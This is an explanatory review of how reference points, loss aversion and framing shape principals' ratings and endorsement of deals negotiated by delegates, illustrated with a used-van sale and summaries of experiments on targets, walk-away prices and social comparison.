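# Reference Points and Framing Effects in Principals' Evaluation of Negotiated Outcomes

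## What a reference point is and how it changes the rating of a deal

A reference point is the outcome a person compares another outcome to. Anything better counts as a gain, and anything worse counts as a loss. In a negotiation, the reference point might be last year's price, a rival offer or the sum the person hoped for. Two people can rate the same deal differently because they compare it to different figures, and one person's rating can change from one day to another for the same reason. Psychologists and economists have studied reference points since the 1970s, along with framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by presenting the same deal in a different way.

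Reference points matter especially when someone else does the negotiating. The principal is the person or organization that has to live with the result, such as a home seller or a firm that needs a supplier. The delegate, such as a lawyer, broker or AI agent, negotiates for the principal and brings back the terms, meaning the deal's price, date and conditions. The delegate usually also comments on how good the terms are, and that comment often includes a number to compare them with.

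Two prices serve as reference points in most negotiations. The walk-away price is the worst price a party would accept, and it normally depends on that party's best alternative if the talks fail. Mann, Warsitzka and colleagues (2025), in *How, when and why do negotiators use reference points?*, describe it as the point where a negotiator is indifferent between agreeing and breaking off. The target price is the one the party hopes to get. Each price divides the possible outcomes into good and bad at a different point. A seller who would walk away below $8,000 and hopes for $11,000 will find any price in between good compared with the walk-away price but poor compared with the target.

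Once the principal knows the terms, they can rate the deal and decide whether to endorse it. A rating is how good the principal says the deal is, for example on a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7. Endorsement is the principal's approval of the deal, before or after it becomes binding. A principal can endorse a deal despite rating it poorly, as when an owner dislikes the price but signs because no better deal is available.

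### The value function

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose among risky options. It proposed that people care about the change from a reference point, whereas economists had usually assumed that people care about where they end up. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) extended the idea to choices without risk, such as trades of one good for another. Its central assumption was loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

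For a seller who gets a price x and judges it against a reference point r, the simplest version of the value function v is:

v(x) = x − r, if x is at least r

v(x) = λ(x − r), if x is below r

λ (lambda) is the loss aversion coefficient. If λ is 2, a shortfall of $100 hurts as much as a surplus of $200 pleases. If λ is 1, gains and losses weigh the same. For a buyer, the signs flip because a lower price is better.

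The straight lines are a simplification. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, which means each additional dollar counts slightly less than the one before. Using straight lines instead of curves changes the size of the ratings of a single sale, but not their order.

A bigger gap is that the formula has no rule for determining which figure a particular person will use as r. Mann and colleagues interviewed 58 experienced negotiators from business, labour unions and politics, who described 61 cases and mentioned 609 specific reference points. Researchers have mostly studied goals, limits and best alternatives, but these practitioners used a much greater variety and often switched from one reference point to another during a single negotiation. They also used reference points to justify results inside their own organisations, and a delegate who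 reports to a principal is in much the same position. Interviews record what negotiators remember using, which may differ from what influenced them at the time. Still, these interviews make it hard to believe that each deal has one natural r.

### One sale, five ratings

In an invented example, the owner of a used van asks a delegate to sell it, and the delegate gets $9,000. The owner's best alternative was a dealer's offer of $8,000. A neighbour recently got $9,500 for a similar van. The owner had paid $10,000, hoped for $11,000 and advertised the van at $12,000.

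| Reference point | r | x − r | Rating with λ = 2 | Rating with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer's offer | $8,000 | +$1,000 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Neighbour's price | $9,500 | −$500 | −1,000 | −500 |
| Price the owner paid | $10,000 | −$1,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| Target price | $11,000 | −$2,000 | −4,000 | −2,000 |
| Asking price | $12,000 | −$3,000 | −6,000 | −3,000 |

The van, the buyer and the money are the same in every row. But with λ at 2 and one point equal to one dollar of gain, the rating falls by 7,000 points from the top row to the bottom. The sale counts as a loss in four of the five comparisons. All five figures are true, so a delegate who mentions only one of them is not lying.

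### How large loss aversion is

For a long time the standard value of λ was 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that this is the median from only 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who chose among lotteries over three sessions with no money depending on their answers. Financial economists still use it in their simulations.

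*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the same project, gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles. It found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102, so 2 is a fair round number for the van. Individual estimates vary much more widely. In the 2021 version, the median was only 1.69, below the mean because a tail of high estimates pulls the mean up. About 94 percent of the estimates were above 1.

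Two earlier meta-analyses that Brown and colleagues discuss produced lower estimates. Neumann and Böckenholt pooled 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose brands, and got 1.49 from a basic model and 1.73 from one that accounts for more of the differences between estimates. Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles on gambles and got an average of 1.31. Against the $11,000 target, the van sale would rate −2,620 with the 1.31 average and −4,500 with the old 2.25.

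In the brand-choice analysis, loss aversion was weaker when the reference point was external, such as a price on display, than when shoppers remembered it. A comparison figure, meaning a number that a delegate reports along with the terms, is also external, so it may well influence the owner less than a price the owner has had in mind for months. This is a guess, because buying groceries is quite different from approving a negotiated deal.

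These numbers may also not fit a plain sale. Many of the estimates come from choices among gambles, whereas selling a van for a certain $9,000 involves no gamble. Brown and colleagues also left out studies that only compared people's buying and selling prices, because the researchers who ran them had not set out to estimate λ. In *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices*, Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2021) measured loss aversion both with and without risk among 660 randomly selected customers of a car manufacturer. They found it in both settings, and people who showed more of it in one tended to show more of it in the other. Because the customers also differed a great deal from one another, using a single λ for all principals is a simplification, and one owner may be much more bothered than another by the neighbour's $9,500.

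Some researchers reject the general principle that losses have more impact than gains. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that the evidence as a whole does not support it. David Gal's doubts go back to 2003, when he repeated a well-known experiment in which owners of a mug value it more highly than other people do. He got the usual result, but as he recalls in Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), his subjects mostly seemed not to care about the mugs, and he began to suspect that inertia explained the result.

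Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argued that the classic findings behind loss aversion cannot show that losses weigh more than gains. These findings include people's refusal of fair bets and their reluctance to trade what they own. In each case, the option that avoids a loss also leaves things as they are, so a general tendency to stick with the status quo would produce the same choices.

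Defenders of loss aversion have conceded some points. In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) dispute part of Gal and Rucker's evidence and their outright rejection of loss aversion, but as the title indicates, they too treat it as dependent on circumstances. The experiments in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* address the objection that the effect disappears when stakes are small. Loss aversion was significant for both small and large sums, but λ was between 1.25 and 1.45, well below the traditional figure.

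The inertia Gal describes can explain why an owner refuses to part with a van, but not why an owner who has already sold it, and has nothing left to decide, feels bad about the price. The many experiments on refused trades and refused bets are also weaker evidence about satisfaction than their number suggests, because they record what people chose and not how they rated a finished deal. When researchers have asked people directly to rate small gains and losses of money, the gains have sometimes had the stronger effect. The right λ for a principal's rating is therefore less certain than the interval from 1.820 to 2.102 suggests.

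Much of the van example holds even if the critics are entirely right. Gal and Rucker dispute the extra weight on losses, but a principal can judge a price by its distance from another price without giving losses extra weight. The last column of the table leaves out loss aversion, and the sale's rating still ranges from +1,000 to −3,000 depending on the comparison, with every sign unchanged.

### Reference points, anchors and norms

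Kahneman's 1992 paper *Reference Points, Anchors, Norms, and Mixed Feelings* distinguishes three roles that a number can play in a negotiation. A reference point determines whether an outcome feels like a gain or a loss. An anchor pulls later estimates or offers towards itself, and can do so even when it carries no information. A norm is what people regard as usual or proper in the situation, and departing from it causes surprise or a sense of unfairness.

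Anchors and reference points are easy to confuse, as the van's asking price shows. After seeing $12,000 in the advertisement for weeks, the owner might come to believe that the van is worth $10,000 on the open market, when an unbiased guess would have been $9,000. That is anchoring, because the asking price has changed the owner's belief about a fact. If the owner knows the van is worth $9,000 but still feels $3,000 short, the asking price is acting as a reference point, and better information about the market would not necessarily help. An anchor can also supply a reference point. If the owner adopts the inflated $10,000 estimate as the standard for the sale, the rating of a $9,000 price drops from 0 to −2,000 with λ at 2.

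Neither version makes $12,000 a norm, because most people expect a used van to sell for less than its advertised price. The neighbour's $9,500 is a better candidate because it is evidence of what similar vans sell for. A seller who gets less may wonder whether the buyer was unfair or the delegate careless. The smallest shortfall in the table might therefore cause the most resentment, which a formula based only on distance in dollars will not capture.

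The mixed feelings in Kahneman's title arise when a person has several reference points at once. An owner who thinks of both the dealer and the neighbour has gained $1,000 and lost $500. If the owner weights the two comparisons equally and adds them, an assumption made only to simplify the arithmetic, the total is 1,000 − 500λ. At λ = 2 the total is zero. At λ = 1.31 the owner is mildly pleased (+345), and at λ = 2.25 mildly displeased (−125). The disputed size of λ did not affect any sign in the table, but here it determines whether the owner is content.

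### A different rating, but usually the same ranking

Changing the reference point in the van example changes the ratings, but the $9,000 sale still rates higher than the dealer's $8,000 offer if the owner judges both against the same point. With λ at 2, the sale rates +1,000 and the offer 0 against the dealer's own offer. They rate −2,000 and −4,000 against the price the owner paid, and −4,000 and −6,000 against the target.

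Using the same reference point for both deals cannot reverse their ranking, because for any fixed r the value function rises with x, so a higher price always gets a higher value. The sale's lead over the dealer's offer is 1,000 points when both count as gains, 1,000 times λ when both count as losses, and something in between when r falls between the two prices. The ranking does not depend on λ being above 1, and it also holds if the value function is curved rather than made of straight lines. An owner who keeps thinking of the $12,000 advertisement may be very unhappy with the sale but would still be wrong to prefer the dealer's offer. When deciding whether to endorse a deal, "is this better than what I would otherwise get?" is therefore a much steadier question than "how good is this?".

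Still, Tversky and Kahneman report that changing the reference point often reverses people's preferences. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which holds only when the owner judges both options against the same reference point, the deal has a single issue and neither option carries a risk, and each of these conditions can fail.

The first fails when the principal judges the options separately. Suppose the delegate had taken the dealer's $8,000 and reported that another dealer had offered $7,500. The principal would rate that deal +500 against the $7,500 offer, but would rate the actual $9,000 sale −4,000 against the $11,000 target. The deal that is $1,000 worse gets the better rating, and a principal who sees only one finished deal has no second price to reveal the mistake.

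When a deal has several issues, such as price and handover date, a new reference point can move the loss from one issue to another and so change which of two packages the owner prefers. Tversky and Kahneman's model covers choices of this kind. When an option is risky, such as waiting for a buyer who may not come up with $10,500, the reference point determines which possible outcomes count as losses, and that can change whether the owner waits or accepts a certain $9,000.

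The dispute over loss aversion matters more for some of these reversals than for others. If the value function is a straight line on each side of the reference point and probabilities are taken at face value, shifting the reference point can reverse a choice between packages, or between a risk and a sure thing, only if λ differs from 1. When deals are judged separately, their ratings can reverse even without loss aversion. With λ at 1, the $9,000 sale still rates −2,000 against the target, and the dealer's $8,000 still rates +500 against the lower offer.

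## Targets and walk-away prices

A high target price makes a principal more likely to get a better deal than someone with a lower target and still rate it worse. Negotiators with high targets tend to get more because they ask for more and hold out longer. But the principal then judges the deal against the same high target, which is hard to reach.

### The target as a spur

Schneider (2004), in *Aspirations in Negotiation*, describes the classic experiment on profit goals, which Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker published in 1960. They gave some participants in a buying-and-selling game a goal of $2.10 and others a goal of $6.10. Those with the higher goal made $6.25, while those with the lower one made $3.35. Everyone kept their profits, and anyone who met the goal could qualify for a second round with a chance to double the money. That second round may explain part of the gap, because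 it added a financial reward for reaching the goal. A private target, such as a van owner's hope of getting $11,000, has no such reward. But Schneider also cites a 1994 experiment on house sales by Sally Blount White and Margaret Neale, in which both buyers and sellers did better with ambitious targets.

Much of the benefit of focusing on a target seems to come from the opening offer. Oesch and Galinsky, in *First offers in negotiations*, review evidence that negotiators who focus on their target open with more extreme offers than those who focus on their walk-away price, and that extreme openings usually lead to better final prices. Opening offers work partly as anchors. In 192 simulated sales negotiated by 384 experienced managers, the two sides' intended opening offers explained more than 57 percent of the variation in the result (Buelens and Van Poucke, 2002).

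The law professor Russell Korobkin argued in 2002 that negotiators with high targets are more patient, and that patient negotiators get a larger share of what there is to divide. *Achieving optimal agreements*, by Leonardelli, Galinsky and colleagues, reports two studies in which attention to goals also kept negotiators from settling for the minimum they could accept.

The value function offers a reason for this persistence. Jennifer Brown, another law professor whose work Schneider discusses, suggests that an improvement brings more satisfaction below the target than above it. Loss aversion implies this if the target is the reference point. With λ at 2, another $100 is worth 200 points to a van owner who is still below an $11,000 target but only 100 to one whose reference point is the dealer's $8,000 and who is already above it, so the first owner has twice as much reason to keep haggling.

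Oesch and Galinsky report that when experimenters varied both sides' targets and walk-away prices together, the walk-away prices predicted the final price better than the targets did. A seller who aims high can get more of the range between the two walk-away prices, but can't make the buyer pay more than the buyer's limit.

### The target as a yardstick

Siegel and Fouraker's results also show that a higher goal can raise negotiators' profits while making those profits look worse against the goal. The higher goal was $4.00 above the lower one but raised profits by only $2.90. Negotiators with the high goal therefore beat it by just $0.15, while those with the low goal beat theirs by $1.25, despite earning only a little over half as much.

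The same arithmetic applies whenever raising the target raises the price by a smaller amount. Suppose the van owner raises the target by $1,000 and the final price goes up by $600 but stays below the target. The owner gets $600 more, but the shortfall grows by $400, so the rating falls by 400 times λ. Loss aversion makes the drop larger, but the rating would fall without it. The owner would be equally satisfied only if the higher target raised the price dollar for dollar.

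Schneider gives the example of a car buyer who aims to pay no more than $500 over the dealer's invoice and ends up paying $1,000 over. This buyer may dwell on the extra $500, even though another buyer, who was willing to pay the list price, may have paid $2,000 more for the same car and been content.

Oliver, Balakrishnan and Barry (1994), in *Outcome Satisfaction in Negotiation*, tested expectancy disconfirmation, the related idea that satisfaction depends on whether a result beats or falls short of what the person expected. According to later researchers, negotiators with low expectations were more satisfied with their agreements than those with high ones. Expectations can differ from targets, as when the van's owner aims for $11,000 but expects $9,500. People who think they are unlikely to reach their target may be less disappointed to miss it than people who expected to reach it.

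In three experiments, Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002, *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*) found that negotiators who focused on their target got objectively better deals than those who focused on a lower bound, such as their walk-away price, but were less satisfied with their deals. Oesch and Galinsky trace both effects to the opening offer. More extreme opening offers led to better prices but less satisfaction with those prices, perhaps because negotiators who treat their own opening offer as the standard see every concession as a loss.

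The last of the three experiments added a reminder of participants' lower bound after the negotiation. In an earlier working paper from the project, *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations*, the lower bound was the negotiator's best alternative, and the reminder came before the satisfaction questionnaire. The reminder made target-focused negotiators more satisfied, although their deals were already made. It also brought satisfaction back into line with results.

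The van example shows why. With λ at 2, an owner who aims for $11,000 and gets $9,000 rates the sale −4,000, while one who thinks only of the dealer's $8,000 offer and gets $8,500 rates it +500. If a reminder leads the first owner to judge by the dealer's offer instead, that owner's rating rises to +1,000, and the higher price gets the higher rating.

### When the other side chooses the comparison

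A negotiator's reference point can also come from the other party. Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments in *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, with 1,522 participants after exclusions. All participants played sellers who received an offer, made a counteroffer and rated how happy, satisfied and pleased they were with the offer on a scale from 1 to 7.

Study 1 involved only sellers. The researchers asked 444 MBA students to sell a condominium and gave them a target of $520,000 and a walk-away price of $380,000, the best offer from another buyer. One group read that successful negotiators recommend focusing on the target, then wrote briefly about what their target meant for the negotiation. Another group did the same for the walk-away price, and a control group got no advice. Every seller then received an offer of $450,000.

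That offer is halfway between the two prices, $70,000 from each. Sellers who focused on the walk-away price rated their satisfaction with the offer at 4.74, compared with 4.05 in the control group and 3.30 among those who focused on the target. The average counteroffers in these groups were $510,092, $521,283 and $534,880, respectively. So the sellers who were most satisfied with the offer also asked for the least, almost $25,000 less than those who focused on the target.

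In the other studies, the buyer's message directed the seller's attention. Study 2a used online participants and a wider range, with a walk-away price of $320,000 and a target of $580,000. Some sellers received only an offer of $450,000. Others received the same offer with a question about how it compared with either the minimum they would accept or their target. The question about the minimum lowered the average counteroffer from $506,778 to $470,200, while the question about the target raised it to $522,717.

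Negotiating experience did not prevent this effect. In Study 2b, 201 professional salespeople whose jobs involved negotiating responded to the condominium scenario, with prices in pounds. Those whose buyer asked about their fallback offer countered with £483,155 on average, compared with £497,914 for those whose buyer asked about their target. The fallback group was also more satisfied.

Study 3 moved to the sale of a restaurant chain, with a target of $10.5 million and an offer of $7.5 million. Half of the sellers had a weak alternative of $4.5 million, and the other half had a strong one of $9.5 million.

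| Sellers | Offer compared with walk-away price | Offer compared with target | Satisfaction, walk-away focus | Satisfaction, control | Satisfaction, target focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | +$70,000 | −$70,000 | 4.74 | 4.05 | 3.30 |
| Online participants | +$130,000 | −$130,000 | 5.37 | 4.91 | 4.16 |
| Salespeople | +£70,000 | −£70,000 | 5.02 | no control group | 4.31 |
| Restaurant owners, weak alternative | +$3 million | −$3 million | 5.45 | 5.05 | 4.46 |
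| Restaurant owners, strong alternative | −$2 million | −$3 million | 1.54 | 2.04 | 1.77 |

The tactic backfired when sellers had a strong alternative. Sellers whose buyer asked about their minimum price were less satisfied than the control group, and they raised their average counteroffer from $9.82 million to $10.34 million. Schaerer and colleagues describe the recipient's power as a limit on the tactic, since a good outside offer makes a negotiator powerful.

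But the powerful sellers in Study 3 had also received an offer $2 million below what they could get elsewhere. The experiment does not show what would have happened with an offer of, say, $9.8 million, which a powerful seller could still count as a gain over the alternative. The simple value function doesn't fit the last row very well either. A shortfall of $2 million should feel better than one of $3 million, yet satisfaction was no higher with the walk-away focus than with the target focus. Perhaps people regard any offer below their walk-away price as one to refuse. The scores were also so close to the bottom of the scale that there was little room for differences to show.

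Most people do not expect this effect. When Schaerer and colleagues asked three other groups which question they would rather ask a counterpart, between 69 and 89 percent chose the one about the target. Among the undergraduates, 60 percent gave relationship reasons for their choice, such as being polite or not causing offence, even though the question about the target leaves the other person less satisfied. A delegate who mentions the principal's target out of kindness while presenting a deal could make the same mistake.

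These ratings concern an opening offer, and nobody in the four experiments went on to bargain with a live opponent. The reminder experiment by Galinsky and colleagues provides more direct evidence about satisfaction with a finished deal.

### Which comparison people make on their own

In each study where the offer was between the two prices, the control group's satisfaction was between that of the other two groups, and in Study 1 it was almost exactly in the middle. Without a prompt, most sellers may have kept both prices in mind, or some may have thought of one and some of the other, and group averages can't show which.

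Henrik Kristensen and Tommy Gärling examined the question in a series of experiments published in 1997. Buyers who saw the seller's first offer as a gain made fewer demands and paid more, according to Oesch and Galinsky's review. What buyers judged the gain against varied, and Del Missier and Fum (2003), in *Contingent Behavior, Biases, and Adaptivity in Distributive Negotiation*, credit the series with showing the role of the opening offer, the market price, the buyer's own walk-away price and even the seller's walk-away price. An unprompted buyer therefore doesn't reliably use either of the two prices that Schaerer and colleagues presented to people.

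Del Missier and Fum's own experiment shows that a third figure, the market price, can easily affect evaluations too. They had 96 students bargain for out-of-print books with a seller that was really a computer program. The screen displayed each book's market price. In every round the students rated the seller's offer on a five-point scale and then stated their own target and walk-away prices. Their satisfaction with the first offer averaged 1.62 when it was 10,000 lire below the market price and 1.15 when it was 10,000 lire above. Both scores are low and they differ by less than half a point, but the market price mattered even to people who had to think about their own two prices in every round.

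Practitioners also vary in the reference points they use. Of the 58 negotiators whom Mann and colleagues interviewed, 42 mentioned goals as reference points and 34 mentioned limits. Only 26 mentioned both, and only 16 mentioned their best alternative agreement, which textbooks treat as the standard for judging any deal. In 38.2 percent of the negotiations they described, the reference point they used after the deal differed from those they had used during the negotiation. Many of them therefore already change reference points after a deal, much as in the reminder experiment, though not always to the walk-away price.

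### When a high target costs the principal a deal

A high target can leave a principal disappointed with a good deal. More seriously, it may lead the principal to turn the deal down, as Korobkin's article on aspirations in legal settlement suggests.

In Schneider's account, Korobkin gives two explanations for this result. The first is that a high target can raise the walk-away price when the alternative is hard to value, as it is for someone deciding whether to settle a lawsuit or go to trial. The litigant overestimates what a trial is worth and then refuses offers that would look acceptable under a realistic estimate. The second is that a high target raises the amount that seems fair, and people often reject offers they consider unfair even when the alternative is worse. In the van example, an owner who has come to see $11,000 as the fair price might refuse $9,000 and end up with the dealer's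 $8,000.

Korobkin called this account the "reference point theory of aspirations". It adds targets to the standard legal model of settlement. Hollander-Blumoff (2025) revisits the theory in a short commentary, *Modeling Hope*. After experiments showed that the theory's hypotheses were plausible, Korobkin reconsidered the usual advice that litigants should always aim high. Mann and colleagues review other research that also found that high goals lead to deadlock more often.

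Some results from the experiments by Schaerer and colleagues support Korobkin's first route. In Study 2a, they also asked sellers for the lowest price they would accept. The instructions had set the walk-away price at $320,000, so sellers didn't have to estimate it. Even so, the average answer was $484,899 after the question about the target, $466,515 in the control group and $433,900 after the question about the minimum. The offer was $450,000, so in two of the three groups the average stated minimum was above an offer that beat the seller's alternative by $130,000. The salespeople's averages also fell on either side of their £450,000 offer, at £472,713 with the target question and £448,026 with the fallback question.

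Some of these sellers may have been posturing, since holding out had no real consequences in a hypothetical sale. Still, the answers suggest that a buyer's choice of question can affect whether a principal endorses a deal, as well as how pleased they are with it. They also show why the best alternative should be distinguished from the minimum a person names. The alternative here was a fixed sum, but the minimum changed by about $50,000 depending on one sentence in a message.

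### Aim high, then judge against the walk-away price

One way to get the benefit of a target without the disappointment is to change reference points after bargaining. Mann and colleagues report that the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson advises negotiators to focus on their target while they bargain, to get a better price, and then to compare the result with their best alternative, so that they are more satisfied with it. Whether this corrects a mistaken rating or just makes people feel better depends largely on where the target came from.

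If the owner chose $11,000 because an ambitious number helps in bargaining, it was never a forecast, and falling short of it reveals almost nothing about the sale. The owner corrects the evaluation by dropping that target afterwards and using the dealer's $8,000, which is what the owner would have had without this deal. The reminder experiment supports this change, because satisfaction matched results better after the reminder than before it. Schneider also warns that disappointment in one negotiation can lead people to set lower goals in the next, so an owner who judges the sale by the dealer's offer may find it easier to aim high again.

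Missing a target can suggest a mistake if the target rested on evidence. Schneider advises negotiators to base their targets on objective grounds such as fair market value. Suppose the owner had aimed for $11,000 because three similar vans had just sold at that price. A sale at $9,000 would then suggest that the owner or the delegate had missed something, and the owner could overlook this by comparing the sale price only with the dealer's offer.

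The walk-away price is also a very low standard for judging a deal. People do not knowingly sign deals that are worse than their alternative, so nearly every deal they sign will count as a gain. If the van had sold for $8,100 when a patient delegate could have got $10,000, the sale would still count as a gain. A principal can decide whether to take a deal by comparing it with the best alternative, but learns much less from that comparison about how well the delegate bargained. The principal also needs to know that when deciding whether to use the same delegate again.

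A mayor whom Mann and colleagues interviewed shows how the switch can become an excuse. The mayor was negotiating for a group of towns that wanted a state ministry to make up for tax revenue lost in the COVID-19 pandemic. The limit going in was compensation for the lost trade tax. The towns received an average of 93 percent of their losses, which the mayor described as the ideal value except for seven percent. The mayor still needed internal approval, and then called the negotiation a success because the result was better than the ministry's opening offer. Everything in that account may be true, but the ministry chose its own opening offer, and a lower one would have made the same settlement look like a bigger success.

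One safeguard is for owners to choose a comparison before they know the result, because afterwards they can nearly always find a flattering one. An owner who decides at the start to judge any sale against the dealer's offer has to keep to that comparison even if the sale beats the offer by only $100. The owner should also write down the walk-away price before bargaining begins, since a high target can inflate it.

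Thompson's advice concerns finished deals, but a principal often sees the terms while the delegate can still go back for more. Buyers in Schaerer and colleagues' experiments wanted sellers to think about the minimum at that stage, and doing so led sellers to ask for less. The principal then needs the dealer's offer to decide whether the deal is acceptable, and evidence about the market to decide whether to push for a better one.

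In all of these experiments, the person who rated the offer or deal was also the one bargaining. Using a delegate separates the two roles, which could make the advice easier to follow. The delegate can pursue $11,000 while the principal judges the result against $8,000. But the principal has usually chosen the target and will probably remember it. It's also unclear how well a target works for people who bargain for themselves and know they will discard it afterwards. Galinsky and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave their reminder after the bargaining.

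## What others paid and what the other side gained

Besides their own targets and walk-away prices, principals compare their deals with other people's results. An external comparison is with someone else in the same role, such as the neighbour who got $9,500 for a similar van. An internal comparison is between the principal's share of the surplus and the counterpart's in the same deal. A party's surplus is the difference between the price and that party's walk-away price. If the van's buyer would have paid up to $9,800 and the owner could have got $8,000 from the dealer, a price of $9,000 gives the buyer a surplus of $800 and the owner a surplus of $1,000.

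In five studies, Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004, *What makes negotiators happy?*) found that negotiators are more satisfied when they learn that others in their role did worse, but less satisfied when they learn what the other side gained, even if it gained less than they did.

### One other pair's price

In Study 1, 354 students bargained in pairs over a used truck. Buyers could get another truck for $5,500, and sellers had another buyer who would pay $3,500. Afterwards the experimenters pretended they had forgotten to hand out the satisfaction survey and had started the debriefing too early. They asked one pair in the room to announce its price, which was about $5,500 in some sessions and $4,500 in others. Then everyone filled in the survey, which included an 11-point rating of the outcome and another of the process.

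The sum of the two ratings averaged 12.9 for buyers who had heard the high price and 11.8 for those who had heard the low one. For sellers, it averaged 12.9 after the low price and 11.8 after the high one. The students had just bargained for up to 40 minutes, so they had plenty of other things to base their ratings on.

The effect is modest, about half a point per question, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Each difference is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. Also, everyone in a session heard the same price, so the experiment effectively compares about nine groups rather than individuals.

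The experimenters also chose which pair's price to announce based on the price itself, which the students couldn't know. The average price was $4,746, and no buyer had a reason to pay more than $5,500, so a buyer who felt successful after hearing the high figure was comparing their deal with one of the worst a buyer could have made.

### How much each comparison explains

In Study 2, another 188 business students negotiated the same sale but heard nothing about other pairs. Before negotiating, they predicted the price. Afterwards, they estimated their counterpart's walk-away price and judged how their result compared with those of others in their role. Novemsky and Schweitzer tested how well four models predicted satisfaction among the 156 students who reached a deal and answered every question. The percentages below are adjusted R², the share of variation in satisfaction that a model accounts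 for, with a penalty for each extra predictor.

| Model | Predictors | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own outcome | Own outcome and its square | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Social utility | Own outcome and the counterpart's estimated surplus, with their squares | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Expectations | Own outcome and its distance from the predicted price | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| External comparison | Judged standing among others in the same role | 22.8% | 16.5% |
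| Combined | All of the above | 21.1% | 18.5% |

A model using a single question about other people predicted satisfaction better than any of the other three models. For buyers, it also did better than the combined model, whose additional predictors contributed too little to offset the penalty for including them. The price explained almost none of the buyers' satisfaction. Novemsky and Schweitzer suggest that a price is hard to evaluate on its own, and people who don't know what a truck should cost can't easily tell a good price from an average one.

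The external comparison may lead partly because of how the researchers measured it. Students rated their satisfaction and their standing in the same questionnaire, without knowing anyone else's price. Some may have assumed they had done better than the others because they already felt pleased. Study 1 shows that the comparison can cause satisfaction, but the 22.8 percent probably includes some effect of satisfaction on how students rated their standing.

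### A favourable comparison that disappoints

In Study 3, 265 people at a train station read about buying a rare coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110. Some learned that a friend had paid $100 or $60 for a similar coin, and some learned that the seller would have accepted $70 or $30. Each person read one version and rated their satisfaction with the purchase from 1 to 9.

| Friend's price | Seller would have taken $70 | Nothing about the seller | Seller would have taken $30 |
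|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6.63 | 7.31 | 3.83 |
| Not mentioned | 4.73 | 5.68 | 3.10 |
| $60 | 4.17 | 4.41 | 3.80 |

Learning that a friend had paid more raised buyers' satisfaction from 5.68 to 7.31, and learning that a friend had paid less lowered it to 4.41. Information about the seller lowered satisfaction either way. Satisfaction fell from 5.68 to 4.73 even when the seller would have taken $70 and so gained only $10 on the sale, against the buyer's $30. That drop is not significant by the usual standard (p = .083), although satisfaction also fell in the other two rows.

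The table also casts doubt on the idea that people add up their comparisons, which the first section used to work out an owner's mixed feelings. The friend's price made a difference of 2.46 points when the seller had gained little, but only 0.03 when the seller had gained a lot. When one comparison is bad, a good one seems to help little.

Buyers may mind having got the better of a deal because they feel guilty about the unequal split, or because they regret not saving the money the seller kept as surplus. Study 4 tested these explanations on 155 undergraduates by setting the seller's surplus at $30, $10 or nothing. The results fit regret much better than guilt. Guilt should have made the equal split, where the seller gained $30, the most pleasant outcome, but its average rating was only 3.62, compared with 6.08 when the seller gained $10 and 6.87 when the seller gained nothing.

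Immediate acceptance can cause the same regret. Novemsky and Schweitzer cite a finding by Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec (2002) that negotiators are less satisfied when the counterpart accepts their first offer at once, even if they earn more than negotiators who had to haggle. A van owner who asks for $9,000 and gets it immediately will suspect that the buyer would have paid more. The suspicion is reasonable because a quick yes is evidence about the buyer's limit, but the owner receives the same $9,000 however quickly the buyer agrees.

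### The social utility model

The social utility model in Study 2 came from Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*. They asked people how satisfied they would be with various outcomes of a dispute, for themselves and for the other party. The equation that fitted best was:

U = c + b₁Self + b₂NegDiff + b₃NegDiff² + b₄PosDiff + b₅PosDiff²

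U is satisfaction, c is a constant, and Self is the person's own payoff. NegDiff is the gap between the two payoffs when the person gets less than the other party, and PosDiff is the gap when the person gets more. Each is zero otherwise. The b's are weights estimated separately for each person.

For a fixed payoff of one's own, satisfaction on average peaks when both sides get the same amount, drops steeply as the person falls behind and declines gently as the person gets ahead. Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter approximated the two sides of the original satisfaction curve with straight lines. Being $100 behind lowers satisfaction by about 1.1 points on the 11-point scale, and being $100 ahead lowers it by about 0.3.

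The steep side resembles the loss side of prospect theory's value function, including its slight curve. Miettinen et al. (2019) build on this resemblance and treat getting less than the counterpart as a loss. The counterpart's payoff is then a reference point, much like the dealer's offer or the neighbour's price.

Later studies support the finding that people dislike falling behind. In *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools* (2015), Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter repeated the ratings with British students, Turkish students and American online workers, 717 people in all. Between 77 and 87 percent of those in the analysis minded being behind at least as much as being ahead. *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction* (2021) also reports that envy is stronger than guilt.

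Reactions to being ahead vary much more than reactions to being behind. In each of Beranek and colleagues' three groups, between a quarter and roughly a third of people liked being ahead. Loewenstein and colleagues found that the type of dispute and the relationship with the other party strongly affected how people felt about being ahead, but not how they felt about being behind. In the British replication, students disliked getting more than a pleasant neighbour or fellow student, but hardly minded getting more than an unpleasant one.

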